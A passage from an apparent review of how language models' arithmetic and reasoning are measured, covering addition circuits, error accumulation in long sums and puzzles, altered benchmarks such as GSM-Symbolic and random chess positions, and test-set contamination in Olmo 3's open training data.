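The accuracy figures depend on how the researchers posed the problems. GPT-J answered 23% of additions correctly in the heuristics study and 80.5% in the helix study. The heuristics study used larger numbers and gave the model only the addition problem. The helix study put "Output ONLY a number." before each problem because the researchers had found that results were much worse without it. An evaluator who tested GPT-J only without that instruction could easily have concluded that it cannot add.

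Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, tries to reconcile the two camps by tracing the order in which information appears inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from a layer's internal values. Probes could detect the form of the sum by about layer 14, and carries and the total by about layer 19. The separate digits of the result became clear only in the deepest layers, and in the final stage the model selected the output token. Yan takes this sequence as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than recalling it by rote. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and Yan states that the study does not prove that the model uses it.

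There is reason to doubt that language models handle carries in any simple way. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to copy carry signals between sums, as in the carrying-machine example, using Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Probes could read the carries, and Dalton chose pairs of sums in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Copying values from one sum to the other never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. A method that learns which part of the values to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may spread the carry over many components, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places; the experiment does not show which. Dalton also notes that most earlier work on arithmetic circuits left out sums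 with carries, although carrying is the only part of addition in which one column affects another.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested commercial models using only their inputs and outputs. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for the sum without any working. They accepted a response if the correct number appeared anywhere in it.

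Without a computer program, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. Accuracy fell unevenly, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the failures. In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. The researchers counted an error as misalignment when at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

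A *close carry* error happens at a column whose sum is just large enough to produce a carry or just too small. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 2 instead of 3. A model can also add a carry that isn't needed, as when it begins the answer to 10 + 19 with 3 instead of 2, although the units add up to only 9. Language models write the answer from left to right, so they have to anticipate each carry before writing the digit for the column that produces it.

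| Model | Share of errors explained by the two types | More common type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

Misalignment is linked to how models divide numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. It was clearly more accurate when no digits were left over. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o appear to split numbers the same way, and when they misaligned two numbers, they were most often off by three places. Gemini models, which seem to treat every digit as a token, were usually off by one. However, models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

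Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short program to compute the sum, and the remaining errors occurred when it did not use the program or miscopied the result. The same model can therefore look unreliable or nearly perfect at addition, depending on whether the evaluator lets it use a tool that most users would have.

### Unreliable steps and missing steps

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the close carry errors. Suppose a sum contains n close carries, and the language model gets everything else right. At each close carry, it makes a mistake with probability p, whatever happened at the others. It gets one right with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and all n with probability

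(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so about a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. That gives the following accuracies for whole sums.

| Digits | Close carries | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |

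The last column shows that a machine using the school method scores 1% on 100-digit sums if it gets four out of five difficult carries right. Judged by that score, it seems unable to add, because a correct procedure applied unreliably looks like a missing one when the task is long and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

The shape of the decline also does not show whether a model makes random mistakes or lacks a step, because either can make accuracy fall exponentially with the number of digits. If the no-carry machine, which never makes random mistakes, worked on longer numbers, it would be right whenever no column but the leftmost needed a carry. Its accuracy for d digits would be 0.55<sup>d−1</sup>, which is 55% for two digits, 9% for five and less than 1% for ten.

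Individual errors distinguish the no-carry machine from the unreliable one. The no-carry machine gives the same wrong answer whenever a sum is repeated, while the unreliable machine makes mistakes in different places on different attempts. An evaluator could therefore recover the right answer from the unreliable machine by repeating the sum and taking the most common digit in each position. If mistakes occur independently with probability p at each close carry, the chance that a model gets exactly i close carries right before its first mistake is p(1 − p)<sup>i</sup>. Bie and colleagues compared this prediction with where errors fell in sums that had exactly 15 close carries. It matched the errors of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, very closely and those of most other models roughly, although several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry.

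Other measurements show that accuracy does not fall with length as the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on repetitive tasks, including addition, with all tools disabled. It rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed faster than any exponential curve. The two results are compatible if p is roughly constant within a sum but grows with the sum's length. In that case, the table above understates accuracy on short sums or overstates it on long ones, depending on the length at which p was measured.

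A different formula comes from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They assume that small errors in attention build up over the text and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

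1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>.

With r = 0.0001, the predicted accuracy is almost 100% at 20 digits, 98% at 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. These values reproduce the plateau and the drop. Across eight tasks and about 200,000 questions, the general formula fitted the results of three models well in most cases.

It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically from one length to the next. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model break each number into a list of digits, process the digits by a fixed method and write out every intermediate result. Its accuracy then followed the curve. This supports their suspicion but does not prove it, because the new prompt also made the model write out more steps. If they are right, Gemini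 has several procedures for addition and does not choose among them consistently.

The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, so the accuracy figures do not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The calculation of how errors accumulate over a long task still applies to any model that sometimes makes a mistake.

### What the circuits could have predicted

The traced circuits give good reason to expect carry errors in close cases. A model that estimates the size of a sum instead of carrying column by column should have trouble when the true value is near the point where the carry changes. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. It defines the *carry potential* at a position as the total of the columns to its right, with the nearest column divided by 10, the next by 100 and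 so on. Rounding the potential down to a whole number gives the true carry.

In 312 + 425, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 3 and 7, so the potential is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, well below 1. In 349 + 250, they add up to 9 and 9, so the potential is 0.99. The true carry is 0 in both sums, but a slightly high estimate in the second would produce a carry, and the answer would begin with 6 instead of 5. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal values vary smoothly with the potential and that its errors cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. Bie and colleagues found close carry errors in the same places in much larger models. When Qwen3-4B's output was wrong, its internal values often still contained the right components, and the researchers used them to detect and correct many of the mistakes.

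Carries also matter in multiplication. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B did better on products without carries than on products with them. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of carries from that of an unfamiliar layout. It trained small networks on two-digit addition and tested them on questions that included familiar sums written in a three-digit layout, real three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and real three-digit sums with one. A drop in accuracy on the first set would point to the layout, and a gap between the other two would point to the carry.

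Nobody could have predicted from the three circuit studies that models would misalign digits, because a circuit for numbers that are each a single token has no part that lines digits up. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that such models must have some further method for combining the digits. These caveats were enough to predict that longer numbers would bring new kinds of failure, but not that answers would shift by three places or that results would be better at every third length. The circuits also don't show whether a model runs a program when it has one available, or explain why Gemini appears to switch between methods.

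The circuit studies also leave out most of what happens when a model writes its working before it answers. Dalton had three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B write out their working for the same sums, then gave each one's text to the others and asked for the answer. The final stage's working led to higher accuracy in all three, and all three did about equally well with any given text, so the improvement lay in the text. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 came after its answer and did not match the computation that produced it, but working written before the answer can contain part of the procedure. Researchers who trace only the step from question to answer will not find that part in the circuit.

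## Altered test questions: school mathematics, Tower of Hanoi and chess

Altering test questions requires only the ability to query the model, whereas tracing a circuit requires access to its weights and a task small enough to analyze. The evaluator changes something that would not matter to a general procedure, keeps the difficulty the same, and measures how far accuracy falls. Researchers have used four main kinds of change, and each can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization.

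| Change | Example | Another reason accuracy might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | new names and numbers in a word problem | the new numbers are harder to calculate with |
| Irrelevant additions | a remark about the size of the fruit | the remark seems to matter |
| Greater length | ten disks instead of three | there are more chances to slip |
| Rarer situations | chess pieces placed at random | the position calls for a rule that seldom applies |

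Later sections describe the same kinds of change in software and hacking tests.

Even if difficulty stays the same, the size of the drop does not show how much a model has memorized. Suppose a model can solve a share s of all questions of some kind, and has also stored the answers to a share m of the published ones, whether or not it could have solved them. It scores s on new questions and s + m(1 − s) on the published ones, so the drop is

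m(1 − s).

If a model has stored a fifth of the answers and can solve half of all questions, its score falls by 10 points when the questions are altered. If it can solve 95% of them, its score falls by 1 point, or by 5 points if it has stored every answer. A small drop therefore shows that a model does not need stored answers to score well, but it may still have many of them.

### New questions matched to an old test

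GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models scored above 95%, and many researchers suspected that the questions had leaked into training data.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new test of the same kind as GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final review. The researchers kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large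 as those in GSM8K.

They also checked that the two tests were equally hard. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both tests.

The newer models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new test, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. By the formula above, a 6-point drop is about what one would expect if Phi-2 had stored the answers to an eighth of GSM8K.

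The leading models' scores might not have dropped because the models could solve the problems anyway, or because their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the first explanation. Mistral's largest model was the company's only one whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

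Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Another model's score dropped a lot even though it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training had exposed it to correct solution steps but not to the questions themselves. Developers can also produce a drop without any leak by releasing whichever of several versions of a model does best on the benchmark.

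### New names and numbers

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer. For example, they took a question about the price of a phone call and added a lower rate after 25 minutes, then a discount on bills over $10. In another set, the added clause was irrelevant. These are the scores of four of the 25 models, in percent.

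| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in the questions made little difference to average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for their hypothesis that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

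The drops for new names and numbers are weak support for that hypothesis. The original score rests on only 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a result of 80 or 90 would not be surprising. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the Apple team's significance test left out this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the alternative test, though they consider such tests of little importance to their main point. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the variants, but this adds little support because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model's score would drop.

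Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the original questions were probably easier, since the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that treats versions of one template as related, and found a significant change in eight. When they allowed for the size of the numbers, about half of the significant results disappeared. Five of the eight models also showed no significant drop with any of four other ways of presenting the task, including two that asked for a short program instead of a worked answer. With only 100 templates, though, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance.

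A test of reworded questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU has similar problems. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, GPT-4o rewrote about 100 questions so that they described key people and things without naming them. Six models lost 7.0 points on average, and GPT-4o lost none. But the rewording adds a step, because a model has to work out who or what each description refers to, and GPT-4o may have found its own descriptions easier to follow. One model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test may have recorded its answers incorrectly.

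### Clauses that should not matter

The irrelevant clauses produced much larger drops. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw models treat any mention of a discount as multiplication, regardless of the question. These mistakes look like shallow heuristics. In most school problems every number matters, so a rule that uses every number usually works.

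The Apple team tried to help by showing models eight solved versions of the same question before the one with the irrelevant clause. This made no real difference for most of the models it reported, but a few weaker ones improved a great deal.

Some of the clauses may reasonably have seemed relevant. One question is how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Models that left out the donated items got $39, and a person might do the same, because the wording makes the donation sound like a condition.

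*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tested how much this matters. Apple had not published its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. These lowered scores about as much as Apple's had. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Progress since 2024 cannot explain this, because the version of GPT-4o tested was current when Apple's paper came out.

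The filter may explain some of it. A language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have thrown out the clauses that mislead language models. A second, less strict AI judge kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops were still close to zero. The kiwi question is also hard to call ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. Together, the two studies suggest that models use numbers they should ignore, but much less often than Apple's scores imply.

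### Longer puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. The method is the same for three disks as for ten, so the puzzle seems well suited to testing whether a model has a general procedure.

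In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to compare standard language models with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Reasoning models also wrote less working once the puzzles passed a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the two types of model share a fundamental limitation.

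In reply, Lawsen (2025) argued in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* that the test did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. The comment's two main objections are that a full list of moves for a large tower may exceed the amount a model can write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have been marked correct. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later admitted an error in the comment's estimate of how many tokens each move takes.

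*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the objection that the Apple test included impossible puzzles. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. According to the paper, the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of places in the boat. With three places, five pairs can cross but six cannot.

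The objection about output limits is weaker. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and allowed up to 30,000 tokens per answer. No answer reached the limit, and the study concluded that output length was not the main constraint on the models' performance.

Ordinary slips could also explain the collapse, as they could with long sums. If a model uses the correct method but has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake on each move, its chance of completing all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle correctly is 0.999<sup>1,023</sup>, or about 36%.

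| Disks | Moves | Success with 0.1% errors per move | Success with 1% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0% |

The collapse looks sudden partly because researchers count disks, while the number of moves needed roughly doubles with each added disk. A model that solves seven disks half the time and keeps the same error rate per move would solve eight about 25% of the time, nine 6% and ten 0.4%. Puzzles of the same size can also need very different numbers of moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the shortest solution of the checkers puzzle in the same set as (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 120 for size ten.

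This calculation shows that slips could have produced the collapse, but not that they did. Mistakes in long tasks are often not independent, as Hou and colleagues found with repetitive tasks, and a model that stops early would also score zero. An evaluator could learn more by showing the model positions from the middle of a solution and asking for the next move. A model with the right method would nearly always answer correctly, regardless of the number of disks. Lawsen suggests accepting solutions in other forms, such as a program that prints the moves, because a model can have learned the method without being able to write out every step. The right test depends on the use. If a task requires a thousand correct steps without tools or checking, a model that slips once in a thousand steps will fail most of the time, even if it has learned the right method.

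### Chess positions that nobody plays

With chess, researchers can estimate how familiar a situation is without seeing the training data, because huge databases record the positions that people have reached. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

- *Well-known openings*, each of which occurred in at least 1,000 games between strong players.
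- *Random play*, in which each side made ten random legal moves from the start, and the resulting position did not appear in the database.
- *Random placement*, in which a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers measured how much each move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum. They tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. This is the share of illegal moves when the researchers read each move from its start and target squares.

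| Model | Well-known openings | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Two models from other companies followed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. In standard chess notation, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of positions, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves were no better than random ones when the pieces stood on random squares. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in the openings but by only 6% in the random placements.

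Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence. Finding a good move may be harder in a strange position, but the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should still follow them.

However, strange positions test some rules much more often than familiar ones do. A player whose king is under attack, or *in check*, must respond to the threat. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random placements but only 0.4% of the openings. In random placements, every model made most of its illegal moves when it was in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random placements with a check and 0.9% of those without one. It could evidently follow the rules on a board unlike any in a real game, but it sometimes overlooked an attack on the king. Without the positions in check, every model still made more illegal moves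 in random placements than after random play, but the difference was smaller.

Output limits affected this study too. Claude could write at most 1,024 tokens, and it reached that limit in 40% of the random placements because it began to reason in writing when the instructions called for a short answer in a fixed format. The researchers scored a cut-off answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's rate of illegal moves falls from 72.0% to 54.3%, still far above its 2.2% in openings. The study presented the board in only one text format, which may also have made unusual positions harder to read.

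Extra reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in openings, 85% after random play and 65% in random placements. The model also wrote more for stranger positions, averaging about 3,400 tokens in openings, 11,800 after random play and 17,000 in random placements. The relative improvement per thousand tokens was therefore 22.5% in openings and only 3.8% in random placements. Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

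The paper's figures also support the opposite conclusion. In random placements the average loss fell from about 850 to 299, a much larger drop than in openings, where it fell from about 50 to 12 and had little room to fall further. Illegal moves fell from 65.0% to 12.4% in positions that almost certainly appear in no training data, and they disappeared in positions reached by random play. Working through the rules step by step would explain this, whereas better recall of past games would not. The small improvement per token may mean only that these positions take more work.

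### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applies small changes to very easy questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote new questions and made three close variants of each, for 544 questions in 136 families. They tested 18 models and measured how often each model succeeds on a single try and how often it succeeds every time.

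The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The highest score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

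Repetition alone would produce much of the drop in the best models' scores. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and longer runs less often. So a score of 86% does not show that the models can answer one version of a question but not another. The same five models also succeeded at least once in every family, so they were able to answer, but not reliably. Their successes are unlikely to come from memorized answers, because the questions were new.

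The scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would surprise people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions in text or symbols. The models' main weakness is therefore probably in reading the pictures, which could not be seen from the number of wrong answers alone.

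### Harder variants, human mistakes and familiar changes

The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic and the frequent checks in the chess study probably made the altered versions harder, although the researchers had thought carefully about difficulty. The best safeguard is a comparison group that cannot have memorized the original questions. Zhang and colleagues used two: people who solved both tests under a time limit, and models older than GSM8K. Evaluators can also treat the original question as one more version. If a template has 50 versions and the published one is consistently easier than the rest for the models under test but not for people, its numbers are unlikely to explain the difference.

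People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, and that does not show that they lack a method. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that new names would not throw off a school student who understood the mathematics, but they tested no students. Expert chess players rely heavily on recognizing familiar arrangements of pieces. Pleiss and colleagues accept that people short of time might also choose weaker moves on a random board, but they had no human players for comparison. For illegal moves, they cite an experiment in which experts and beginners looked for attacks on the king with letters in place of the usual piece symbols. The players were slower but made mistakes less than 1% of the time. However, no one in that experiment had to work out a whole random position from a line of text.

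A model that stays accurate on altered questions may have seen similar changes in training. Apple published its GSM-Symbolic templates and questions, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Any model trained since then may have seen thousands of altered school problems, so a good score on another altered version is weaker evidence than it was in 2024.

A model trained on altered questions does not necessarily learn a method that works beyond them. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause each, made from templates that were not in the test. The model got slightly better at new problems with one extra clause and slightly worse at problems with two.

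## Open training data: what near-copies of test questions do to scores

Altered questions give only indirect evidence of what was in a model's training data. A few developers publish that data along with their models, so researchers can search it for test questions. One is the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models.

### Matching words and matching meanings

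The standard search looks for exact sequences. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters. Such searches are fast, and a long match is seldom a coincidence, but they miss reworded copies. If someone replaces every tenth word of a question, no run of 13 words will match. The searches also miss translations and different programs for the same task.

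A semantic search looks for training passages that are similar in meaning to a test question. A language model turns the question and each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's. It finds many reworded questions, but also passages that merely share a topic, so a person or another model has to read the closest matches.

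In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text this way. They covered 1% of the general text from the first and longest stage of training, and all the data from the later stages. For each test question, a Gemini model judged whether up to 100 close matches in each dataset were *semantic duplicates*. A passage counted as one if learning to solve its task would be enough to solve the test question.

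One exercise in MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution uses a loop and a list of items still to be processed. A passage in the training data does the same job with a function that calls itself, and the two programs share almost no text.

The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a collection of harder competition problems. They then ran developers' published filters on the duplicates.

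| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word match (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The MBPP result is more secure than the CodeForces one. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, it would find at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated passages more than 99% of the time. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. Any that remain hardly affect the MBPP result, because the single closest passage was a duplicate for about 90% of the questions, compared with only 28% for CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because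 the judge also missed some real duplicates and they left most of the general text unsearched, but given the false duplicates, the 76% could be either too high or too low.

The same search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model and has since corrected the error.

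### Gains on questions without a copy

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers *fine-tuned* Olmo 3 (trained it further on a small, chosen dataset). They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on copies of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories. Each mystery has two suspects. All scores are in percent.

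| Benchmark | Training material | Copied half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
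| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, and the model did just as well on mysteries it had seen no copy of. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow generalization* when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A model that had only stored answers would have improved only on the copied half, while one that had learned a general procedure for solving mysteries should also have improved on other detective stories.

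The way MuSR is built suggests how a model could improve across the whole benchmark without learning a general procedure. A program generates each mystery from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. A model that learned to check both suspects for these three things would improve on every mystery in the set, but perhaps not on stories by a human writer. Olmo 3 may have learned this shallow heuristic, but the researchers did not trace what it had learned, so this is only one possible explanation.

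Fresh questions of the same kind would not expose such a rule. GSM1k's problems are modeled on GSM8K's, so a model that had learned patterns specific to GSM8K would do well on both. The small drops in score that Zhang and colleagues found in leading models are evidence against memorized answers, but they don't rule out shallow generalization.

The evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is much weaker than the evidence that they extend to its other half. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's control, where guessing gives about 24%, so the control may have been too hard to show any improvement. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions. Only MBPP had a closely matched control, the programming test HumanEval, and there the score rose by 11.7 points after training on semantic duplicates, more than the gain on MBPP itself. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4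 points, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but it looks more like a broader improvement in programming than a shallow one.

The researchers also trained the model on the non-duplicate passages closest to the test questions. This produced no clear gain on any benchmark, and they conclude that a shared topic is not enough to raise scores. The comparison is less informative for MuSR because Olmo 3's data contained nothing resembling that benchmark's mysteries.

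A further experiment used a smaller share of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates, which suggests a rate of 4 in 10,000 (0.4 × 0.001) for each question. The researchers therefore mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this set, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse late in training.

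Spiesberger and colleagues describe this amount of duplication as natural, but that is true only for simple programming exercises. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Duplicates of the 125 questions also made up 5% of the training set, and the models saw them in a short final stage, where they probably have more effect than when scattered through trillions of words. The experiment shows that a modest number of near-copies can raise scores on questions that were not copied, but it does not measure how much of any published score comes from this.

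### Exact copies and long answers

Longer answers give a model more chances to deviate from a memorized text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, a controlled study by Stanford University, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and others. They trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training data. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions.

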